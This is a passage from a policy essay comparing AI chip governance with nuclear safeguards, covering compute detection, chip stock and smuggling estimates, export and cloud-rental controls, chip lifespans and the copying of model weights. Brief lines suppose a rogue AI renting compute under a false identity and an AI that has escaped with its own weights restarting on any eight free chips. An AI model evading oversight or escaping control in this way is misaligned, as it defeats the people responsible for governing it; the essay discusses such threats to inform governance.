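Small sites are far harder to detect by their power use. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, about the draw of fifteen eight-chip H100 servers, and would be 1.5% of the load in a 10-megawatt data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that even when the power draw is plain, it cannot be used to tell AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat,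 but they can't show what kind of computing it is doing either. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity does better. In tests on ten types of model, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. If it were wrong about 5% of jobs of either kind, and ten jobs in a thousand were undeclared training runs, it would flag nine or ten of those runs and about fifty other jobs. Inspectors could visit all sixty or so. The larger worry is that the tests took place on cooperative systems, and nobody has systematically tried to fool the software by disguising a training run.

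Sales records are the best source for estimating the total number of chips. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling AI chips to other companies, reported more than $5 billion in revenue from them in 2024. If they all sold for $10,000 to $15,000 each, the price range of AMD's main model that year, that would be roughly 330,000 to 500,000 chips. You et al. refine this with estimates of which models sold in which quarter. Google makes chips mostly for its own use, so You et al. start from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, to estimate their number. Epoch AI also tracks how many wafers and how much packaging and memory the chip designers use, which gives a rough check on the totals.

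These methods are weakest for China, where American officials most want a count. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 to about 805,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. You et al. think the low figure may count only chips made entirely in China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque.

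### The world's stock and its error

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and it assumed that about 16 million of them were running. The stock tripled during 2025. In late 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity sold each quarter was rising about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the total would be about 50 million by the end of 2026.

None of these totals comes from a physical count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals for individual chips and periods that mostly span a factor of two, so the true figure could be about 1.5 times higher or lower than the estimate. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, the largest seller, and least reliable for Amazon. The total covers five chip designers, does not subtract retired chips, and includes some chips that are not yet installed. It also converts every chip to a common unit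 using its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

Even a small percentage of such a stock is a lot of compute. Take a round 10 million H100-equivalents, half of what Epoch AI thinks had been sold by the end of 2025. One percent of that is 100,000 chips, as many as the largest AI data center in the world held in September 2024, by Epoch AI's count. At 30% utilization they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 31,500,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP

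in a year, enough to train Llama 3.1 405B more than twenty times over.

The error in the world total would hide a loss of that size, just as the yearly balance of a large plant can miss 80 kg of plutonium. It would also hide the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock on Epoch AI's median estimate. Unlike the plutonium balance, the chip estimate can improve greatly with access. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so inspectors admitted to their data centers could count most of the stock instead of estimating it. Other owners would still hold nearly six million of the 20 million H100-equivalents.

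Hiding 100,000 H100s in one place would be difficult, because their servers alone would draw nearly 130 megawatts. They would be hard to pick out if they were spread over thirteen 10-megawatt sites, because many ordinary data centers are that size.

### What the significant quantity of compute would be

The IAEA can plan its inspections because it has decided how much missing material matters. Chip inspectors would need a similar figure, which depends on what the chips are for. The table shows how long different numbers of diverted H100s would take to complete training runs of three sizes at 30% utilization. Like the IAEA's conversion times, it assumes that the thief has everything else ready, including the building, power and network.

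| Diverted H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 386 days | 11 years | 106 years |
| 10,000 | 39 days | 386 days | 11 years |
| 100,000 | 4 days | 39 days | 386 days |

If inspectors visit every 90 days and want to prevent a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, the significant quantity is about 4,300 H100s. For 10^26 FLOP, it is about 43,000. If they worry about someone running a stolen model, it may be a few dozen chips or fewer.

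Nuclear physics largely determines what quantity of material matters to the IAEA. If every 100 fissions in a lump of plutonium cause 90 more in the next generation, the reaction rate falls to about 0.02% of its starting value after 80 generations. If they cause 110, it grows about 2,000-fold. Adding a little plutonium can move the lump from the first case to the second, which is why there is a critical mass.

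A developer adding chips crosses no similar threshold. Under the scaling laws, a language model's error falls roughly as a small power of the training compute. If the exponent is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%, whether the model is small or very large. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, accordingly compares compute with oil and steel. More oil helps a country however much it already has, and there is no threshold amount that makes it an oil power. The essay notes that performance has risen with training compute for over a decade and across several orders of magnitude, though no one knows whether this will continue.

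Some abilities appear fairly suddenly because a modest improvement in reliability can turn a poor tool into a useful one. If a task has twenty steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task in 12% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it in 82%. But developers can't say in advance how much compute a model will need to become that reliable, and better training methods keep lowering the amount. So even if there is a dangerous level of ability, it does not correspond to a fixed number of chips.

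Regulators often set limits on risks that rise gradually, as they do with driving speed. The IAEA's threshold is itself partly a convention, since the US Department of Energy uses a smaller one for plutonium. Inspectors could use a compute threshold in the same way, to decide which sites to visit, how often, and when a missing batch of chips warrants a search.

Regulators do not seem to need a critical mass of compute to set a rule. But the two plutonium figures differ by a factor of two and rest on physics that does not change, while the candidate compute figures in the table differ by a factor of a hundred. The compute figures also become outdated, because the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that a fixed threshold will keep separating risky systems from safe ones. A regulator would have to revise the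 figure regularly and defend each revision against companies and states that wanted a different one.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the means to halt advanced AI development worldwide. Doing so would require someone to choose a significant quantity for compute. They list the question of which compute would need monitoring after a halt began as open for research. They also note that outsiders can see today's largest projects because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change. If it did, a sensible significant quantity might be too small for satellites or power meters to detect, and inspectors would have to rely on tracking each chip from the factory.

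## Withholding chips through a concentrated supply chain

Because so few factories make chips, tracking every one from the factory is conceivable, and governments can try to stop chips from reaching a particular buyer.

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factory, so TSMC makes them in Taiwan using ASML's lithography machines. TSMC or a packaging company then mounts each processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build these packages into servers, which data-center owners use themselves or rent out. Each supplier in this chain can refuse to sell to the next company.

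The table's shares for design, lithography and fabrication come from IAPS and date from about 2025. The cloud figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and is for the end of 2025.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share | Whom they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, then Google, AMD and others | Nvidia 80–95% | Data-center owners |
| Lithography | ASML | All extreme-ultraviolet machines | Chip factories |
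| Fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung | TSMC about 90% of the most advanced logic chips | Chip designers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, between the three | Chip designers |
| Packaging | TSMC, then specialist firms | TSMC the largest | Chip designers |
| Cloud | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of the world's AI compute | AI developers |

The figure for Nvidia's share of design excludes most of Google's chips, because Google rents them out instead of selling them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If total sales grew at the pace described above, that was between a fifth and a quarter of all the AI compute sold that quarter. Nvidia can therefore no longer shut a buyer out on its own, although both it and Google are subject to American law.

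ASML is the hardest supplier to replace. Its extreme-ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, instead prints fine features by exposing each layer several times on older machines. Sastry and colleagues mention this kind of substitute, which is significantly less efficient.

Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over chips made abroad using certain American technology. Because of this rule, TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, in 2020. Huawei found a way around the refusal, and in 2024 chips that TSMC had made for another Chinese designer turned up in Huawei's AI processors. In December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to certain high-bandwidth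 memory, which Huawei had been buying abroad.

Nuclear exporters have a harder time refusing a customer than chip exporters do. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has 6 to 59 makers, so one maker's refusal achieves little unless the others refuse too. The group's dozens of member governments therefore have to act together, and they decide by consensus. A few governments can withhold advanced chips without such a body, but the trade can reopen if one of them changes its mind. Requiring consensus doesn't rule out exceptions either. In 2008 the group exempted India from one of its main export conditions, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

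### Refusing to sell and refusing to rent

A government can keep someone from using chips by blocking companies from selling them or renting them out through the cloud. A seller can refuse only before delivery, because afterward the chip works for whoever has it, unless its maker has built in location checks or a remote lock. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time by closing the account.

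Renting chips resembles the long-established trade in uranium enrichment, in which electricity companies send uranium to a plant in another country and get it back enriched to the level they need for fuel. The plant's operator sets that level, so it knows what it has handed over. But a cloud company knows how many chips its customer used and for how long, and usually doesn't know what the customer computed. The customer can also download a finished model when the rental ends.

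Cloud companies therefore have to judge the customer. Banks must verify their clients' identities under "know your customer" rules. Sastry and colleagues describe, without prescribing, a similar requirement for cloud companies, which would also have to report very large computing jobs to regulators. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for such checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such checks would also affect a rogue AI, which would have to rent computers under a false identity or hijack someone else's.

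Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but until late 2026 they appeared free to rent them abroad, and they made good use of this. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that TikTok's parent company ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He also said that Malaysia had been building about three gigawatts of data centers within a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

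BIS moved to close the gap on 16 November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the new rule. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere outside the United States, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number, and an H100 scores 15,832. The limit works out at

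12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

At 30% utilization, 758 H100s would need about 17 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is therefore low enough to hinder large training runs, but it would not stop a customer from running a stolen model, which may take only a few dozen chips. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, but if it linked those chips for one training run, the sites would probably count as "linked data centers", whose capacity BIS adds together.

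The rule makes chip sellers responsible for checking their customers' customers. As The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, a seller must collect the data center's records of screening its tenants, including who ultimately owns each one. If the data center withholds them, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers non-Chinese tenants that train models for Chinese companies. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

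The text still does not cover chips in American data centers, since nobody has exported those, and its legal basis is uncertain. BIS earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule covered renting all along. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the change as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority, which suggests that it may be challenged in court.

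### Selling the H200 to China

Washington loosened its rules on selling chips while it was tightening those on renting them. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips that have a performance score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which scores 20,919, both qualify. Nvidia's newer B200 scores 36,000 and does not.

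Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for exporting the chips. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

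Beijing then did much of the withholding itself. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but the buyers held back after guidance from Beijing. The Chinese government was promoting domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in processors that had passed through American territory. Some chips got through later in the year. According to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while around 600,000 waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the H200 and related licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

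An H200 has the same processing score as an H100, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong came to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly as many as smugglers are thought to have brought into China in two years.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated their number from both ends of the route. At the export end, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025. These totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected diversion.

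The upward adjustment is the weakest part of the method. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all diversion, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Its central guess relies on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chip diversion. This method gives an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

At the Chinese end, reporters have counted sellers. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors offering banned chips and the *New York Times* nearly 100 stores. For that year Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each moving roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. The middle of those ranges, measured in ratios, is about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, so

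75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which would raise the year's total to about 146,000 chips. The full model, which also covers 2025 and accounts for newer, faster chips, gives an estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI combines the two ends into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI compute in China. Other published estimates are lower but within that interval, though they provide only weak confirmation because they share a source. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor figures from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from CNAS's work to reach its estimate of 452,000. CNAS (2025) had searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock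 of around 100,000 H100s. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. IAEA inspectors similarly compare one facility's reported shipments with another's receipts, but nobody has the authority to demand an explanation for discrepancies in the chip trade.

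Prosecutors have begun to act on some of the larger cases. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, American authorities arrested a co-founder of Supermicro and two colleagues in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that they sent Nvidia servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, using false documents and dummy equipment to get past auditors. They allege that the scheme covered $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly identifies only $510 million worth as having reached China. Days later, agents arrested three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. Most of the allegations that Epoch AI collected have not yet been proven in court.

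These cases show that the supply chain is no longer concentrated after the chips are made. One company makes nearly all of them, but by the time they are in servers they have passed through assemblers, distributors, cloud companies and brokers in several countries. BIS has responded by requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion likely. American companies building data centers there are exempt but must report their shipments every month.

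### Whether controls buy enough time

Supporters argue that the controls can work even if some chips get through, because a rival who gets fewer chips, later and at a higher price, falls behind in a field where scale matters. Smuggled servers, for example, resell in China for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI.

Supporters also point to China's own production. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, cites a forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Measured by processing score, Huawei's output would equal about 210,000 to 550,000 H100s, roughly what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2025 alone. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and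 perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The memory makers may therefore matter as much to the controls as ASML does.

Critics see the same record as evidence that the controls failed to exclude China. By the median estimate, smugglers brought in enough chips for about 150 clusters, each able to perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Chinese firms rented more chips abroad, and the controls gave Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, whom IAPS quotes, argued in 2025 that scarcity was pushing Chinese companies toward training methods that use compute very efficiently. He thinks China will inevitably make leading chips too, and will then have both the chips and the efficient methods.

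IAPS replied that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on chip imports and companies would sell their stock. Beijing has since gone further than a tariff and held H200s at the border. It probably accepted a shortage now to reduce its dependence on foreign chips later, not because it thinks scarcity helps its AI companies, which kept smuggling chips and renting compute. That supports Villasenor's prediction about motives but not yet his prediction about output. The figures also don't show how much of China's shortfall the controls caused. Leading clusters cost billions of dollars, and American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones even without the controls.

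The evidence fits the supporters' limited claim better than it fits claims that withholding chips gives control or is futile. China held roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, including chips it made itself, while the United States held 72%. But the American advantage depends on Washington's policy, which has both tightened and loosened within a year. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, might go to China in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

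### The Khan network

Nuclear controls have leaked too. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them, along with parts from European suppliers, to build its enrichment program. From the late 1980s he and a group of businessmen sold designs, machines and components to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made some of the parts, and many shipments passed through Dubai.

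In October 2003, Western governments had the German-owned ship *BBC China* diverted to an Italian port, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons program that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

Iran's enrichment program grew from the network's designs. The network also helped North Korea with enrichment, though the bomb North Korea tested in 2006 used plutonium from its own reactor. Even so, most countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not, and Sastry and colleagues count the controls as a partial success despite North Korea.

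The system survived partly because Khan's customers bought the means to make bomb material, which took them years to put to use. Libya had ordered thousands of centrifuges but had assembled only small test cascades when the ship was stopped. That delay gave intelligence agencies time to find the network. A smuggled AI server, by contrast, can begin training a model on the day it arrives, so customs officers who seize it a year later recover hardware that could already have done a year's computing.

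Governments could also break up Khan's business by pursuing a fairly small group of people, and most of the world wanted it gone. In 2004 the UN Security Council, with China voting in favor, required every state to maintain export controls on goods related to nuclear weapons. No such agreement exists for chips. Chinese law allows a shop in Shenzhen to sell servers exported from Malaysia or Taiwan in breach of American rules.

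## Chips are reused, and the models they produce can be copied

A server that reaches a shop in Shenzhen can work for years, but a bomb core can be used only once because the explosion splits part of it and scatters the rest. An unused core hardly changes, since plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, and 8 kg in a vault loses less than 12 grams in half a century. Traces of another isotope slowly turn into americium, which makes old plutonium harder to handle, but a plant can remove the americium chemically. Governments still have to guard plutonium that their reactors made in the 1950s.

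Fissile material is a stock that its owner keeps or uses up. A chip provides a flow of operations for as long as someone runs it, and its owner can't save unused capacity for later. A chip also does no damage just by existing. A diverted chip's value to its new owner therefore depends largely on how long it keeps running.

### How long a chip lasts

People often repeat that about 9% of AI chips fail each year. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) cites David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, for that rate, compared with roughly 5% for ordinary processors. SpaceDaily attributes the same figure to Meta. Zeoli (2026) shows in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* how people arrive at it. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days, including 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. At that rate, those two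 causes would produce about nine stoppages a year for every hundred chips. But Meta was counting interruptions to the job rather than permanent chip failures, and most memory errors clear after a restart.

Records of chips that operators actually replaced give much lower rates. Zeoli cites Delta, a university research cluster in Illinois, which replaced six cards in all. Its annual replacement rate was 0.36% for A100s, the generation before the H100, and 0.82% for H100s. The H100 rate is imprecise because it rests on about two replacements in 146 days. Delta's chips were also used less than most chips in training clusters. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found its A100s in use 51% of the time and its H100s 41%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran its chips harder, keeping 27,756 V100s, an older model still, at over 80% utilization for five and a half years. Only 0.4%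 of them ever reported a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip cannot correct.

Faults that stop a job without killing a chip are much more common. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, and at that rate 1,000 chips would have one every day or two. It is uncertain how many of these need a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies of failed training jobs. Restarting on the same hardware was enough in 22.7% of cases in one and 73% in the other. Good operators lose little time either way. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

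Stolen or smuggled AI servers would probably be harder to keep running than legally bought ones, because whoever holds them can hardly send them back to the manufacturer for repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the faults needed repair by the vendor.

Many owners give up chips before they fail, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. People disagree about how soon that happens, and most of those arguing have money at stake. Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a company reports higher profits if it assumes a longer life for its chips. The investor Michael Burry thinks the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. But Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, says the cycle that people thought was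 four years is probably eight, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*.

The shortest estimates of chip lifespan have the weakest support. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* gives one to three years under heavy use, citing an unnamed architect at Google. Zeoli traces the claim to a single post from 2024. Google's head of AI infrastructure has since said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old chips run at full utilization. According to Goedecke, a blogger, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. The big cloud providers have withdrawn older Nvidia models seven to nine years after launch.

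Rental prices also suggest that old chips remain worth running. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a chip's economic life ends when its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its work. A six-year-old A100 is well short of that point. Zeoli finds that it rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. This test applies only to owners who sell computing, and a secret laboratory or government program could keep a chip running at a loss.

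Chips are used in the largest training runs for only part of their working lives. Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For the V100 and later designs, the last such model trained on each chip appeared a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Bader estimates that chips are used for training for 18 to 24 months and then for inference for another five years. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI counts from the design's release, and many buyers get their chips a year or two later.

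### A thousand chips over five years

The 1,000 H100s from the earlier example, at 30% utilization, perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year. The table shows their cumulative work if every chip survives, if 9% die each year, and if 5% die each month (the top of IBM's range) and none are repaired.

| Running time | No losses | 9% lost each year | 5% lost each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 × 10^25 | 0.90 × 10^25 | 0.71 × 10^25 |
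| 3 years | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 years | 4.7 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Even under the last assumption, the cluster passes the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about twenty months. The middle column is already pessimistic, because Delta replaced so few cards.

A diverted chip keeps providing compute for as long as it works, so the number of missing chips that should worry an inspector depends on how long they stay missing. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 4,300 H100s if the thief has to finish before an inspection in 90 days, but only about 210 if nobody finds them for five years. Few people would want a model that took five years to train, because better ones would exist by then. Still, a number of missing chips is hard to interpret without a length of time, while 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb whether it has been missing for a week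 or a decade.

By the same arithmetic, seizing stolen chips is still worthwhile long after the theft. If police find the 1,000 chips after two years, the thief has already used them for 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP but loses the 2.8 × 10^25 that they could have performed in the next three. With stolen plutonium, by contrast, police recover either all of it or, after an explosion, none. Seizing chips in the middle of a training run may not stop it, because training software saves the weights at intervals so that the job can resume after a failure. A thief who stores these copies elsewhere can continue from the last one on other chips.

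Intruders can also use chips without removing them from the owner's building. Someone who steals uranium has to take it away, which leaves a shortfall in the plant's inventory. Hackers who get into a data center leave every chip in its rack, so an inspector counting chips would find none missing. Sastry and colleagues point out that the owner can easily expel hackers after detecting them, for instance through unexpected energy use. Detecting them may be harder. Delta's chips stood idle about half the time, so an intruder could have used the spare hours without slowing anyone's work. The cluster's users also submitted more than 1.4 million GPU jobs over the period that Cui and colleagues studied, so a few strange ones would be easy to miss.

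One cluster can train many models in turn. The European Commission's example of a small language model took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and 1,000 H100s could train about 125 of that size in a year. Epoch AI found that each chip design since the V100 had trained an average of 9.3 of the largest models. That figure covers everyone who owned the design, so it doesn't show precisely how many models any one cluster trained. Because chips can be reused, nobody can calculate a maximum number of models from a quantity of chips, as a nuclear inspector can calculate a maximum number of bombs from a quantity of uranium.

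### Copying a finished model

Centrifuges are reusable, as chips are, so reuse alone does not break the comparison with nuclear technology. The larger difference is that a trained model can be copied. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, so at two bytes per weight it is an 810-gigabyte file. Someone could copy it over an ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second in under two hours.

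Enriched uranium, like a trained model, remains usable after the machines that made it are brought under control, but it can't be copied. A state whose stock contains 100 kg of uranium-235 has four significant quantities, and if it gives one away it has three. Anyone who downloads a model can give copies to others and keep their own.

Controls on training chips are therefore only as effective as the security of everyone allowed to have the chips. What the training produced can also be passed on without copying a file. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this among the ways around legal limits on training compute. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments need strong cybersecurity, and rules that are in place before dangerous weights become widely available.

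Their claim that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to such a release needs a qualification, since copied weights are as useless without chips as a bomb design is without fissile material. They explain in a footnote that they treat the two differently because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. The contrast between copied weights and a bomb design is therefore one of quantity.

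### What a copied model still needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a standard server of eight has 640. Rounding each weight to one byte usually reduces accuracy only slightly, and at that size Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes and fits on one server. A model that took 16,384 chips to train can therefore run on eight, about one two-thousandth as many. If the IAEA's significant quantity of uranium-235 shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 25 kg to about 12 grams. Safeguards could not work at that scale, because measurement errors at a large plant run to tens of kilograms.

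The chips need not be new. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that ran language models for a year. The cards now sell for about $60 each in bulk, and the whole cluster, with its used motherboards and network cards, would cost about $22,000 to build today. A new server with eight Nvidia B200s costs about $600,000. Old chips have little memory and slow connections, so each card computed as little as one layer of the model and passed its result to the next. By the paper's figures, sixteen cards worth $960 can run a model with 70 billion weights. The team stress-tested the cards beforehand, threw out the weak ones and kept 10% in reserve.

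This is a practical reason to verify the disposal of old chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A V100 is now far too slow to train a leading model, so a regulator who thinks only about training would see no need to verify its disposal.

But the old cluster was also slow at running the model. Cao and colleagues' figures for speed per dollar imply that all 128 cards produced less than a tenth as much text per second as eight H100s. They also used much more electricity per word, so the cluster made economic sense only where power was cheap. Sastry and colleagues note that developers can compress or distill a large model to run on a wider range of hardware, but the smaller model is usually somewhat less capable.

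Chips thus keep part of the role that fissile material plays even after a model has leaked, because the number of chips limits how many copies can run and how fast. A thief with 1,000 H100s could run 125 copies of Llama 3.1 405B, one on each eight-chip server. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect a state's power to depend on both how many chips it has to run AI systems and how capable those systems are. Denying access to chips works best against projects that need a lot of computation, such as breaking into thousands of networks at once or doing the work of a large staff.

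Controlling chips works badly where a few good answers are enough. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen. Anyone who obtains the design can share it widely, and it remains available after the chips that produced it are switched off. Eight chips for a week might be plenty, and no accounting system for the world's chips would detect that they were missing.

Denying access to chips after a leak also has to continue for as long as anyone has the file. A bomb-maker who loses the plutonium has to steal or produce more, but someone who loses a server can keep the weights on a disk until they find another. The same applies to an AI system that has escaped with its own weights. Switching off its chips stops it at once, but any stored copy could start again wherever eight chips were free.

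## Chips are widespread and serve every purpose

Eight free chips are not hard to find, because universities, banks, hospitals and film studios use AI chips, as do the companies that build the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Even within Google, DeepMind probably uses slightly less than half of the chips. A government that wants to stop a dangerous project without stopping everyone else needs a way to tell them apart. Nuclear regulators can make much of this distinction using the enrichment percentage of uranium.

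### How enrichment separates a power station from a bomb

Ordinary reactor fuel is uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and no amount of it can make a nuclear explosion. At 20%, a bomb is possible in principle but would need hundreds of kilograms of metal. At 90%, a few tens of kilograms are enough. A country can therefore run nuclear power plants without ever holding material fit for a weapon. It doesn't need to reprocess spent fuel either, since it can buy fresh fuel and store the old.

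This lets exporters sell nuclear power stations without supplying the means to make a bomb. Klyman and Piliero count nearly 50 countries whose nuclear energy arrangements with the United States are meant to prevent proliferation. The United Arab Emirates, for example, promised in its 2009 agreement not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors that a South Korean company built.

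Enrichment levels also show when a state has gone too far. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 3.67%. When Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, inspectors could measure the level in samples. Nobody had to prove Iran's intentions to see that no power station needed such fuel.

Klyman and Piliero overstate the case when they write that bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. France reprocesses spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, and some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium. American submarines use weapons-grade fuel, and a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from IAEA safeguards to power its own submarine. But these exceptions are few enough for governments to negotiate them one at a time.

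### What a chip's settings reveal

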